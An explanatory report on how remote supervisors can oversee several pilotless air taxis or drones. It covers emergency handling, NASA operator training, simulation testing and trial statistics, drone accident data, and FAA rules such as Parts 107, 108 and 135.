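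| 5:00 | Aircraft 1 lands at North | Ana watches the pad and keeps controllers informed |
| 8:00 | Aircraft 2 lands at Harbour, where a medical team is waiting | Ben |

Ana deals with the battery first because Aircraft 1 has only one place to land and three or four people on board. The sick passenger is just as urgent, but the hospitality manager can start helping him without her. She hands over Aircraft 2 rather than Aircraft 1 because, despite the emergency on board, the aircraft itself is working normally, so the briefing is short.

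Landing at the nearest vertiport would not necessarily get the man treated sooner. If an ambulance needs 12 minutes to reach North, he would land after four minutes and wait on the pad for another eight, whereas at Harbour a doctor could see him after eight minutes in all. If his heart stops, his chance of survival falls with every minute before someone uses a defibrillator, so a vertiport four minutes away with a defibrillator and trained staff would be the better choice. The hospitality manager needs to know which vertiports have both, and should coach the other passenger through chest compressions in the meantime.

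That change of plan would send two aircraft to North within a minute of each other. If North has only one pad, Aircraft 2 would have to land and the ground crew would have to clear the pad before Aircraft 1 arrived. That is too risky because Aircraft 1 cannot wait. The fleet manager follows the whole fleet, so they are the right person to spot this conflict. They could ask for a second landing area at North or find Aircraft 2 another site with a defibrillator.

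One person speaks to controllers for each aircraft. Ana speaks for all three until Ben confirms that he has Aircraft 2, and then he makes its calls. The hospitality and fleet managers pass requests through the two supervisors, because a controller who hears different plans from different people can't tell which plan the aircraft will follow.

Aircraft 3 can wait because it keeps to its route and avoids traffic by itself, and Ana's next decision about it is more than ten minutes away. She can also postpone accepting new flight plans, answering routine messages and writing reports. But she should still check Aircraft 3 after the first calls, and hand it over if Aircraft 1 has not landed by the time Aircraft 3 needs a landing decision.

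Ana could still manage this case without a reserve, because Aircraft 2 is already flying to the right place and needs only a call for priority. Two aircraft that both needed new destinations would be much harder to manage.

The help button in Boeing's concept can also start an emergency procedure, so pressing it might send Aircraft 2 to North before anyone has checked the pad. Aerospace America's *Wisk shares details of its nearly autonomous concept of operations* gives a different account, in which passengers cannot intervene and supervisors speak to them only in extreme circumstances. A safer design would connect the button to the hospitality manager and leave any diversion to the supervisor. The aircraft would still need a rule for when the link has failed and nobody can answer.

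### What NASA teaches its remote pilots

NASA Langley developed a course in 2023 for operators who would command small drones flying beyond anyone's sight. Until then, a safety pilot in the field had always been in command and could take over. Revesz and colleagues describe how the course prepared operators to work without a safety pilot.

Candidates needed two lower qualifications, one for operating a control station in the field and one for doing so from a remote centre, and had to have passed a medical examination. Only five met the criteria. The course first covered the software, flight planning and crew communication, followed by a 40-minute simulator test. The trainees then spent two and a half hours on routine flights before moving on to nine emergency scenarios in random order. After that they flew real drones, but never practised emergencies such as a motor failure with them.

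Some scenarios test whether a trainee can use a second source of information. When satellite navigation fails, the trainee has to track the drone by radar and a separate position signal. In another scenario, a light aircraft appears on the airspace display but not on the main control screen. Other scenarios test judgement about automation, such as when the drone has to avoid traffic close to the edge of its permitted area. In the hardest scenario, both control links fail and another aircraft approaches while the drone is flying home. The trainee can no longer command the drone and has to keep everyone else informed.

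An air-taxi company could reuse much of this, but not one of the accepted responses to the navigation failure, which is to switch off the motors and let the drone fall before it drifts out of its area. None of the nine scenarios includes passengers, a second aircraft or a handover to a colleague, so a supervisor's course would need to add all three.

The instructors made trainees explain each step and the reason for it. The explanations showed that some of the most confident trainees, often those who had flown most recently, had a shallow or mistaken understanding of certain systems, which a test of actions alone could have missed. These trainees also rushed and skipped steps. Less confident trainees responded late and said little to the crew, but improved as they learned how the systems worked.

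All five passed, and none had to repeat a scenario more than once. That shows the course is practical, but not how well it works, because the instructors judged competence themselves and there was no comparison group. Revesz and colleagues call for objective measures and for tests of how long the skills last.

### Whether supervisors need to be pilots

Wisk has tested its control station with both pilots and non-pilots but has not published how the two groups compared. For now, whether remote operators need to be pilots has to be judged from the tasks they perform.

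A remote supervisor who has no manual flight controls doesn't need a pilot's hand-flying skills, but must understand weather, airspace and radio procedure, and recognise when a small oddity is the start of something serious. Pilots have usually learned these things, though a company can teach most of them on the ground. Air traffic controllers have a different advantage, because they already follow several aircraft at once and routinely hand them over to colleagues.

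Experience on one system may not carry over to another, as happened at Nogales, so hours on the actual control station are likely to matter more than total flying hours. A fair rule would admit people from any background who pass the same demanding test. The first supervisors should still include experienced pilots and controllers, because nobody yet knows which parts of their knowledge are missing from the procedures.

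### Keeping skills for rare events

A supervisor could work for years without meeting a particular kind of emergency. If one flight in 10,000 has an emergency that needs the supervisor's help, someone who oversees six flights an hour for 1,500 hours a year, or 9,000 flights, would meet about one a year. If there are ten equally common kinds, each would come up about once in 11 years.

Routine work does little to fill that gap. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments, and a supervisor's job consists almost entirely of that kind of thinking.

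NASA requires its remote pilots to have recent experience within the last 90 days. That interval may be too long to maintain emergency skills. Revesz and colleagues noticed that trainees often forgot part of what they had learned, and needed to revise, when two or three weeks passed between training sessions. These were beginners, and thoroughly practised skills usually last longer. But a rule that counts any recent flight would let a supervisor stay qualified for years on uneventful trips.

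Short, frequent practice is better than one long day a year, partly because NASA's instructors found that trainees absorbed little after four hours. Practising two emergencies in a half-hour simulator session every fortnight would cover a set of nine in ten weeks and take less than 1% of a full-time supervisor's hours. The instructor should vary the details and sometimes include a false alarm or no emergency, so that people learn to diagnose the problem instead of recognising the exercise.

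Some of these sessions should involve the whole crew. Even if Ana and Ben each know their own tasks perfectly, they can both call the same controller, or each assume that the other is responsible for Aircraft 2. Hospitality and fleet managers need the practice as much as supervisors do, because they make some of the first decisions in a medical emergency.

Supervisors should practice emergencies on a separate simulator, never on a live control station, where they might divert a real aircraft in response to a drill or dismiss a real warning as part of one. The reserve supervisor can train between periods of duty but not while on call, because training would occupy the one person the company is keeping free for a real emergency.

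## Testing the oversight before service and monitoring it afterwards

Training can only prepare supervisors for a job that people are able to do. To find out whether people can supervise a given number of aircraft from a particular control station, a company has to test the whole arrangement, preferably while the design is still easy to change.

### From a task model to the real aircraft

Wisk first models the supervisor's tasks, then makes mock-ups of the screens, and then runs human-in-the-loop simulations, in which real people do their job with simulated aircraft and traffic. Flight tests follow the simulations.

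| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Task and workload model | Whether the planned tasks fit into the time available | Whether people work as the model assumes |
| Mock-up | Whether people can find and understand information on the screen | How they cope when the situation is changing |
| Human-in-the-loop simulation | How people respond to dangerous failures, including several at once | How they behave when lives depend on it, and failures nobody thought to simulate |
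| Flight with small drones | How the control station works with a real link, weather and sensor errors | The effects of an air taxi's speed, battery limits and passengers |
| Flight with the real aircraft | Whether the aircraft, link and control station work together | Responses to failures that are too dangerous to stage |

In *High Density Vertiplex*, Schaefer, Petty and colleagues (2024) describe NASA flight tests that used small drones as cheap, low-risk stand-ins for air taxis. Some flights involved several aircraft, and the researchers asked the operators how usable the system was. Operators of small drones know that a crash would mean losing only equipment, so they may be calmer than someone responsible for passengers.

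Tests with larger aircraft can start with one part of the system. In August 2025, Wisk flew a Bell 206 helicopter at Hollister to test a ground radar that remote operators might later use to avoid traffic, according to NASA (2025). A company can also combine a real aircraft with simulated traffic, so that the supervisor works with a real link and busy airspace without the risk of a collision.

Flight test results should be used to update the simulator. If a radar detects small aircraft at 2.5 nautical miles instead of the expected 3, the supervisor's margin in the earlier head-on example falls from 13 seconds to 5.5. Simulator results based on the expected range would no longer apply.

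### Five remote pilots in one airspace

*Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, by Petty and Ghatas, describes a NASA simulation called the Multi Operator Technology Assessment. Five remote pilots in two control rooms each flew one simulated drone through shared airspace. The drones' autopilots and flight computers were real hardware. A separate service checked the pilots' flight plans for conflicts before take-off.

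Each day, the pilots flew five 40-minute scenarios in the same order. The first two were normal flights. In the third, one drone made an emergency landing across another's path, and in the fourth, one returned home early around a no-fly zone. The fifth combined both emergencies. After each scenario, the pilots rated their workload and performance from 1 to 10.

| Average rating | Normal, separate routes | Normal, crossing routes | Emergency landing | Early return | Both emergencies |
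|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.85 | 4.08 | 3.97 | 3.95 | 3.81 |
| Effort | 3.15 | 3.28 | 3.32 | 3.41 | 3.19 |
| Own performance | 7.69 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 7.57 | 7.68 |

Petty and Ghatas report that workload rose slightly as the scenarios became more complex, but mental demand was lowest in the scenario with two emergencies. Practice may explain this, because the pilots had already seen both emergencies that day. The averages also include pilots whose drones had no emergency. If one pilot in five rated an emergency two points more demanding, the average would rise by only 0.4, which is easy to miss when individual ratings have a standard deviation of about two.

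Pilots rated their awareness of their own aircraft between 5.6 and 5.9 out of 7 on average in every scenario, but their comments were more informative. Some wrote that warnings from the flight-plan service interfered with controlling the drone, so they dismissed them with little time to read them. The simulation also exposed software faults that made drones skip waypoints or enter no-fly zones, which the team planned to fix before flying. Finding these faults was enough to make the simulation worthwhile, although it provides little evidence of how reliably pilots intervene.

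Petty and Ghatas call the results exploratory because all participants repeated the scenarios in the same order, some data were missing, and researchers sometimes stood in for absent participants and also filled in the questionnaire. The study is also limited because all the participants came from NASA Langley and had already trained on the system. In their conference slides, Petty and Ghatas (2025) report nine participants and suggest that having too little else to do may have weakened the participants' focus.

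Other tests have similar limits. The Wing study by Adams and colleagues analysed one-hour trials with six of the company's own pilots, and Wisk has published no scores from its July simulation with NASA. Employees who know a system are good at finding its faults, but their results probably make it look easier to use than it would be for a new supervisor.

### Reading the measures

People use the NASA Task Load Index (TLX) to rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. It works well for comparing two designs with the same group of people. However, no accepted score separates safe from unsafe workload, and someone who never noticed an emergency may honestly report an easy session.

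The Bedford scale measures how much spare capacity people had during a task. They say whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable and whether it was satisfactory, and their answers lead to a rating from 1 to 10. A rating of 7 or more means the workload was intolerable or the task impossible. The scale suits supervisors better than TLX does, because a supervisor with no spare capacity cannot handle a second problem. Wisk used both scales in its simulation with NASA.

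Situation-awareness probes are factual questions put to the supervisor, such as which aircraft will land next. Researchers check the answers against the simulation. Probes are more trustworthy than self-ratings because people can't report what they failed to notice. But a question about an aircraft may make the supervisor look at it, so some sessions should run without probes.

Eye tracking records where someone looked but not what they understood. It is most useful for explaining a missed alert. If the supervisor never looked at the alert, the display probably needs to change. If they looked and did nothing, the problem may be the alert's wording, their training or too many false alarms. Wisk also records heart-rate variability, which tends to fall under mental strain. Speaking changes it too, so the readings are harder to interpret when a supervisor keeps talking to controllers.

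Response times and missed events are the closest measures of whether oversight works, but an average can hide a failure in either. Suppose supervisors have 15 seconds to act, and they respond in 8 seconds in 19 trials but take 70 seconds in the twentieth. The average is 11.1 seconds, which is within the limit even though one aircraft in 20 did not get help in time. If the researchers discard the slow trial as an outlier, the average falls to 8 seconds and the results no longer show the failure.

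### How many trials are enough

If the chance of a missed intervention is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1%, a company would still see no misses in 300 trials about 5% of the time. So 300 trials without a miss rule out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. For *n* trials without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n* at the same confidence.

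| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

NASA planned about 32 emergencies for its Multi Operator Technology Assessment simulation. Even if the pilots had handled all of them perfectly, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 9%. NASA did not design the simulation to measure failure rates, but a company could easily present a similar test as proof that its oversight is safe.

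The miss rate a company needs depends on how often its aircraft rely on the supervisor. If one flight in 10,000 would crash without the supervisor's help, and supervisors miss 1% of these cases, one flight in a million crashes. If one flight in 1,000 needs that help, the miss rate has to be 0.1% for the same crash rate, and supporting that figure takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. It may be cheaper to make the aircraft less dependent on supervisors than to prove that supervisors are that reliable.

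The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which they aren't if ten people do 30 each, because someone who misreads an alert once is likely to misread it again. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction reduces those 300 trials to the equivalent of about 77, which can rule out only rates above about 4%. With 60 people doing five trials each, the equivalent is about 214 trials and the limit is 1.4%.

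Testing operators with unexpected failures takes time. If each two-hour session contains one such failure, 300 trials need 600 hours, or 75 eight-hour days on one simulator. That is feasible for an aircraft maker. Three thousand trials would take 750 days, so the company would have to use several simulators or make a weaker claim.

### Pass criteria set in advance

Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) say in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that crews do not always react to failures as designers expect. They found no established industry guide to validating human–machine interaction in aircraft safety assessments. A company therefore has to propose its own criteria and should agree them with the regulator before the first trial. The numbers in this table are examples.

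| Test | Example of a pass |
|---|---|
| One urgent failure, without warning | No missed interventions in 300 trials by 60 people |
| Response time | At least 95% of responses leave a quarter of the available time unused |
| Failures on two aircraft at once | The supervisor deals first with the more urgent one, and resolves or hands over the other in time |
| Failure near the end of a quiet four-hour session | The same limits apply as in busy sessions |
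| Wrong decision by the automation, with no alert | The supervisor corrects it in time in at least 90% of trials |
| Failure with no written procedure | The supervisor finds a safe option in time |
| Routine work during an emergency | No unanswered calls from controllers and no late landing decisions |
| Workload | No Bedford rating of 7 or more |

The tests should include failures that have no procedure, because handling them is one of the main reasons to keep a human involved. Neogi and colleagues cite research on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those malfunctions the pilots had no checklist or procedure to follow.

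The 90% limit for undetected automation errors would be far too low if the supervisor were the company's only protection against them. It is more realistic where another safeguard exists, such as a vertiport that can refuse an aircraft.

Participants should not have helped design the system or seen the test scenarios. They should include the least experienced people the company would qualify as supervisors. The test should also include the rest of the crew, because adding people does not always help. According to Aptima, a Eurocontrol official told NASA's working group on flights with several aircraft that adding a second operator had caused confusion in some operations where the two operators' roles were unclear.

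If the system fails a test, the company should fix the cause and repeat the affected tests with new participants. It should report every attempt to the regulator, because otherwise it could keep repeating a test until a group passed by chance.

### What drone accidents say about operators

Accident studies differ widely on how often operators are at fault. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), written for the FAA, reviews accidents involving American military drones. *Over a decade of UAV incidents* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) examines medium and large drones using reports from nine investigation organisations. *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* (2025) covers reports to Australia's transport safety bureau.

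| Accidents or incidents | Number | Share involving human factors |
|---|---|---|
| Predator, US Air Force | 12 | 67% |
| Hunter, US Army | 32 | 47% |
| Pioneer, US Navy | 239 | 28% |
| Shadow, US Army | 24 | 21% |
| Medium and large drones, 12 years to 2024 | 77 | 55% |
| Australian reports, 2008–2019 | 290 | 34%, as a leading cause |

British figures on human error differ even for the same type of accident. *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control* (El Safany and Bromfield, 2025) attributes 6% of the accidents studied mainly to operator error and 34% to manufacturing failures. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, attributes over 30% of the loss-of-control events reported in 2021 to human error.

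Part of the disagreement comes from who writes the reports. Investigators examined only ten of the 290 Australian cases, and pilots reported the rest themselves. The study found no cases caused by supervision or company management, but a pilot's short account of a crash would rarely mention a decision a manager made months earlier. These percentages cannot predict how often an air-taxi supervisor will make a mistake, and the details of individual accidents are more useful to a designer.

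After a failed landing damaged one Shadow drone, its crew sent a command to stop the engine. The aircraft's antenna was broken and did not receive the command, which stayed pending at the control station. When the same station took control of a second Shadow, that aircraft received the command, stopped its engine and crashed. The command would have been harmless if it had specified which aircraft it was for. Williams attributes the accident to a crew that skipped checklist items and to a display that did not clearly show the pending command.

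Predator pilots could not override the autopilot with the flight controls. To switch it off, they had to go through four menus, which took about seven seconds, more than half of the 13-second margin in the head-on encounter. Testers can find problems like this with a stopwatch long before a full simulation.

Automatic landing removed one common human error and added a new kind of failure. Pilots landed the Hunter and Pioneer while standing nearby, so left and right were reversed for them when the aircraft flew towards them. Landing errors accounted for 47% of the Hunter's human-factors accidents and 68% of the Pioneer's. The Shadow lands automatically and had the lowest share of human-factors accidents, but failures of its landing system contributed to a quarter of all its accidents.

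In 55% of the British accidents, the operator did not attempt a recovery. El Safany and Bromfield explain that operators had too little time, lost sight of the drone or received no warning that it was out of control. Operators recovered the aircraft in only three cases. Most of these drones weighed under 10 kilograms, so the percentages may not apply to air taxis, but a supervisor without time or a warning would be equally unable to recover an air taxi.

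El Safany and Bromfield also found fewer accidents among operators with more flying hours, and they suggest setting a minimum. More practice probably helps, but they cannot establish this from their data because they do not know how many operators had each level of experience. A company can avoid this problem by recording how many flights and alerts each supervisor handles, as well as what goes wrong.

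### What to record in service

| Record | What it helps the company find |
|---|---|
| Every alert, with the times of detection, display and response | False alarms, slow responses and delays in the link |
| Every override, with its reason and result | Faults in the automation and mistaken interventions |
| Commands that the aircraft refused or received too late | Cases in which the supervisor had less authority than the design promised |
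| Near misses, including those the aircraft resolved alone | Hazards that have not yet caused an accident |
| Number of aircraft, calls and handovers at the time | Whether problems increase with workload |

These records can miss the most important failure, when a supervisor should have acted but did not, because there may be no alert, command or override to log. People from outside the shift should therefore replay every diversion and a random sample of ordinary flights, looking for moments when a supervisor should have stepped in.

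Staff also need a way to report problems without fear of punishment. Britain's CHIRP scheme takes confidential reports from drone operators, including concerns too minor for the normal reporting system, according to ARPAS-UK's *CHIRP UAS/Drone Feedback Edition 8*. Successful interventions are worth studying too. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed drone pilots about incidents where they had intervened in automated flight. An air-taxi company could ask its supervisors what first made them suspicious, then add that cue to the display or training.

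### When to lower the approved ratio

Service experience accumulates too slowly to replace pre-service tests. If one flight in 10,000 needs the supervisor's help, a company would have to fly three million times to observe 300 interventions, so it has to act on earlier signs.

Slow responses are a good early sign because they are much more common than missed emergencies. Suppose the company counts a response as late if it is slower than 95% of the responses in testing. If nothing has changed, about five in every 100 will be late. Ten or more late responses in a batch of 100 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so that is a reasonable threshold for lowering the ratio from 1:3 to 1:2 and investigating. If the true rate of late responses had doubled to 10%, each batch would have about a 55% chance of reaching that threshold.

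A missed intervention that could have killed someone should lead to an immediate reduction in the number of aircraft per supervisor, even if it is the first. The reduction should apply to every supervisor who uses the same control station and procedures, because these may have contributed to the miss. A sudden rise in overrides or refused commands should be investigated before the number is reduced, because the automation may be at fault and giving each supervisor fewer aircraft would not fix it.

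Changes to the alerts, flight software or control station can make the original test results obsolete, so the company should repeat the affected tests before returning to the full number of aircraft per supervisor. It should also retest before reversing a reduction caused by poor performance, because a few uneventful weeks with two aircraft per supervisor don't show that a supervisor can manage three.

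## Getting approval in the United States

A US company needs FAA approval before it can put one person in charge of several aircraft. Parcel drones and air taxis come under different rules, but both sets of rules grew out of the assumption that every aircraft has its own pilot.

### One pilot per drone unless the FAA agrees

Most commercial drones under 55 pounds fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations. According to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, the main limit is that nobody may manipulate the flight controls or act as remote pilot in command or visual observer for more than one drone at a time.

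Part 107 puts one remote pilot in command of one aircraft, and that pilot must hold an FAA certificate. The eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* makes this person "directly responsible" for the flight and gives them the final say over it.

The FAA can waive section 107.35 for an applicant who shows that the flights would still be safe. Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application* reproduces a model application that the FAA wrote for a flight of four identical eight-rotor drones. The firm has won such waivers for drone light shows and for swarms that spray crops. One pilot can fly hundreds of drones in a light show, but the drones follow a choreographed plan over a closed-off area, and the crew can stop them all at once.

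Delivery companies need more than this waiver. Part 107 also requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight, and the FAA does not waive that requirement for anyone carrying other people's goods for payment. The companies therefore had to be certified as air carriers. In 2019 Wing became the first drone company to receive a certificate under Part 135, the rules for charter and commuter airlines.

A Part 135 applicant writes manuals and training programmes, and FAA inspectors check that its staff follow them. The company then asks for exemptions from rules that make no sense for a drone, such as the requirement to carry documents on board. The drone needs either its own exemption or a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. In 2022, Matternet's M2 became the first delivery drone to receive one. Section 107.35 does not apply to these flights, so the number of drones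 per pilot depends on each company's approvals.

The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) counts seven drone companies with Part 135 certificates, a small number after about six years. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the industry association AUVSI, complains that a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) has kept companies from growing. The complaint is fair, but case-by-case approval lets the FAA examine each company's ratio of aircraft to remote operators along with the system that supports it.

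### Who does what under Part 108

On 7 August 2025 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed Part 108, a general rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. It would cover flights at or below 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, with lower limits for some uses.

Companies could apply for a permit or a certificate. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, the agency could issue permits promptly. A delivery permit would cover up to 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each, including the parcel. Operations with larger, heavier or faster drones, or with bigger fleets, would need a certificate. The FAA would review these operations thoroughly, and the company would need a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks.

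Every operator would need an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator. Despite the title, the operations supervisor is a manager who might never look at a control station during a flight. According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), proposed section 108.305 would make this person responsible for the safety of the whole operation, compliance with the rules and adequate staff training. Under section 108.310, the flight coordinator would have "tactical oversight" of the aircraft, which is the job Wisk calls supervising.

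Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* compares the coordinator to a traditional pilot in command, but the operations supervisor would have final authority. If a coordinator saw smoke drifting across a delivery area and wanted to bring six drones home, a supervisor who thought the smoke was harmless could overrule them. Under Part 107, a pilot would make that decision for their own drone. A company that wants real oversight should state in its manual that a coordinator can stop any flight without asking first.

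Section 108.810 would require "simplified user interaction", in which the drone flies itself and the coordinator sends high-level commands, such as to return to base or land. Wisk's design, which has no control stick, is similar, but the legal requirement would apply to every manufacturer.

Under the proposal, one coordinator could oversee several drones. The maximum would depend on the system and the operation, as the proposal sets no industry-wide ratio. The fleet limits restrict how many drones a company has in use, not how many one person watches. The FAA would have to judge each company's ratio without an agreed method.

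### Dropping the pilot certificate

Flight coordinators would not need a pilot certificate. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes the change as a move from individual certification to "Organizational Accountability". The company would decide who is qualified and answer to the FAA for that decision.

The FAA reasons that if software flies the drone and the coordinator cannot steer it, a licence that tests piloting has little to do with the coordinator's job. Safety then depends mostly on the manufacturer's design and the company's procedures, so the FAA would rather regulate those. In its 2026 strategy, the FAA writes that automation should "reduce reliance on individual decisions and actions".

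The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest union of airline pilots, has long argued that people who command drones in shared airspace should hold pilot certificates. The union has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but a drone that steers itself still needs a coordinator who understands weather and airspace.

A certificate also protects pilots who refuse an unsafe flight, because they can point to their own legal duty and to a licence they could lose. A coordinator's authority would come from an employer who may be losing money on every grounded drone. But the FAA could act directly against the company's permit, which might get the attention of the managers who set the shifts and the ratio.

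A short FAA test of general knowledge could address much of the union's concern without requiring a full licence. It would keep most of the benefit of the FAA's approach, but employers wouldn't set the whole standard themselves. This would matter most at permit level, where the FAA would check less closely.

### Objections to automation and right of way

Some drone companies think the proposal automates too much. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators objected to losing manual control. The drone maker DJI makes the same complaint in *Part 108 can unlock BVLOS. Let's make sure it works for everyone*, pointing out that people fly most of today's drones by hand.

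DJI sells many of those drones, so it has a large financial stake in the rule. Manual flying is also a poor fallback over a slow link. Still, an inspector who has a fast local link and is flying close to a bridge may reasonably want to nudge the drone sideways manually. The FAA could allow this for drones whose software blocks dangerous inputs, and keep the stricter rule for fleets that one person supervises.

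Existing operators worry about the move from Part 107 to Part 108. According to DLA Piper, companies could no longer get new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, and industry groups found no clear way for current waiver holders to switch. The groups asked the FAA to recognise these operators' safety records.

Pilots' groups have fought hardest over right of way. Today a drone must give way to crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to the drone (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, busy Class B and C airspace, and the most densely populated areas.

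This matters for oversight because a coordinator can't respond to an aircraft that the system never detects. The pilot of the crewed aircraft would then have to see the drone and avoid it. Suppose a small aeroplane flying at 100 knots meets a delivery drone flying at 50 knots head-on, and the pilot spots the drone from half a nautical mile away, which is optimistic for something so small. They would collide 12 seconds later, and the FAA allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft and react.

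NAAA, the trade association for agricultural aviation, alerted its members to the lack of pilot certificates and the right-of-way change. Crop-spraying pilots work below 400 feet, where these drones would fly, and are busy watching for wires.

The FAA says everyone should carry a device that broadcasts their position. Its strategy calls for aviation to move on from "looking out of plexiglass windows" to avoid collisions. Broadcasting would help coordinators a great deal, and it works at distances too great for people to see other aircraft. But the benefit comes only once nearly everyone has working equipment. Until then, giving priority to the less visible aircraft seems the wrong way round. A drone that can detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting would be safer for both.

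### Where the rule stands

Congress ordered the rule in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. The FAA missed the first deadline, for publishing a proposal, by almost a year. It then received about 3,100 comments. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period on the proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, but only for comments about position broadcasting and right of way. According to Ryan, a later report by the Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

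The final rule went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. It was still there on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline for publishing it. The FAA may have changed the text since August 2025, so the duties and section numbers above may not match the final rule. Section 107.35, the waivers and the Part 135 certificates remain in force for now.

The industry does not expect the rule to resolve every issue. Officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call it a starting point for commercial growth.

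### What a pilotless air taxi needs

Part 108 would not help Wisk because it does not allow drones to carry people (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025). An air taxi company needs a type certificate for the design, an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft and an air carrier certificate for the business. It also needs people the FAA accepts as qualified to command the flights.

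The FAA classes most winged air taxis as powered-lift, meaning they take off vertically and cruise on wings. It has no standard design rules for them. In its proposal for powered-lift pilots and operations, the FAA (2023) said it would certify them as "special class" aircraft, which lets it put together requirements for each design from its existing rules. In 2024 it published such requirements for air taxis from Joby and Archer, both with a pilot on board.

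During certification, the manufacturer lists what could fail and how bad the result would be. The worse the result, the rarer the failure has to be. The manufacturer can count on the crew to notice and handle a failure, but has to show that this is reasonable to expect. If Wisk claimed that a supervisor would catch a wrong diversion, the FAA could ask how quickly, and how many other aircraft the supervisor would be watching. Wisk mostly doesn't count on supervisors in emergencies, so its software has to meet the safety target without their help.

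It is unclear whether the control station should count as part of the aircraft. When the FAA certified small delivery drones, its type certificates covered the aircraft, and it set conditions for the ground equipment separately. For an air taxi, a change to the station's alert display could matter as much as a change to the flight computer, so the FAA would be wise to put both through the same approval.

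### Rules that still presume a pilot

The FAA finished its powered-lift rule in October 2024. The rule created a way for pilots to qualify on these aircraft and adapted the operating rules for a ten-year period. Aerospace America reported that the 2023 proposal had not embraced "simplified vehicle operations", the industry's term for using automation to reduce what a pilot has to know. The FAA was being cautious even about aircraft with a cockpit. Aircraft without one also face obstacles in several older rules.

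| Federal rule | What it presumes | What the FAA has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 91.3, pilot in command | One person has final authority and can break rules in an emergency | Whether a supervisor can hold that position for three aircraft at once |
| 91.113, right of way | Someone can see other aircraft and avoid them | Which detect-and-avoid equipment is an acceptable replacement |
| 91.105, crew at their stations | The crew sit in the aircraft with seat belts fastened | What counts as a crew station on the ground |
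| 135.117, passenger briefing | The pilot in command makes sure that passengers get a safety briefing | Who checks that they understood a recording |
| 135.243 and the powered-lift rule, pilot qualifications | The pilot has a licence, ratings and flying experience | What a supervisor has to know instead |

The seat-belt rule needs only an exemption. The pilot-in-command rule is much harder to adapt, because its emergency power assumes that the pilot can give one flight their full attention. If two of a supervisor's aircraft had emergencies at the same time, the supervisor would be legally responsible for both.

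The rules on crew size cause a similar problem. The FAA sets the minimum crew for an airliner by assessing workload, including collision avoidance, communications, systems monitoring and command decisions. These factors are also a good basis for assessing an air-taxi supervisor's workload. But the rules set a number of pilots per aircraft, which so far has never needed to be less than one, and Wisk is asking for one supervisor to oversee three aircraft.

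A company can petition for exemptions one at a time, as the delivery companies did, by showing that they are in the public interest and keep an equal level of safety. Exemptions are harder to get with passengers on board, and a long series of them would be an odd way to regulate a national air-taxi service. A general rule would take time, since Part 108 will have needed at least 31 months from the act of Congress to a final text. At that pace, a rule for pilotless passenger flights started in January 2027 would be finished in August 2029 at the earliest, well after the start of the 2028–2032 period in Boeing and Wisk's plans.

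### Starting without a pilot or removing one later

Wisk presented its Gen 6 aircraft in 2022 as a candidate for FAA certification with no pilot on board from the first passenger flight. Its simulation with NASA was partly meant to produce evidence for the ratio before regulators had to decide on it. Starting without a pilot spares Wisk from designing a cockpit and then removing it, but the FAA would have no record of the same aircraft in service with a pilot on board to handle unexpected problems.

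Remotely supervised cargo aircraft are too heavy for Part 108, since a loaded Cessna Caravan weighs more than six times the proposed 1,320-pound limit. But the Caravan already has a type certificate, so a company that modifies one can ask the FAA to approve only its changes rather than the whole aircraft.

In 2023, Reliable Robotics announced that the FAA had accepted its certification plan for an automated flight and navigation system. The plan relied on existing rules and asked for no special conditions or exemptions. Late that year, the company flew a Cessna Caravan in California with nobody on board while a remote pilot watched from about 50 miles away.

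That plan covers how the aircraft's systems get approved, but it does not by itself change the operating rules. Regular flights with an empty cockpit would still need a way to meet the see-and-avoid requirement and a decision on who is pilot in command. Meanwhile, the company can fly the automation with a pilot on board and record every time the pilot has to step in. Those records would be very useful to any regulator if they also covered what the pilot noticed that a remote operator would have missed.

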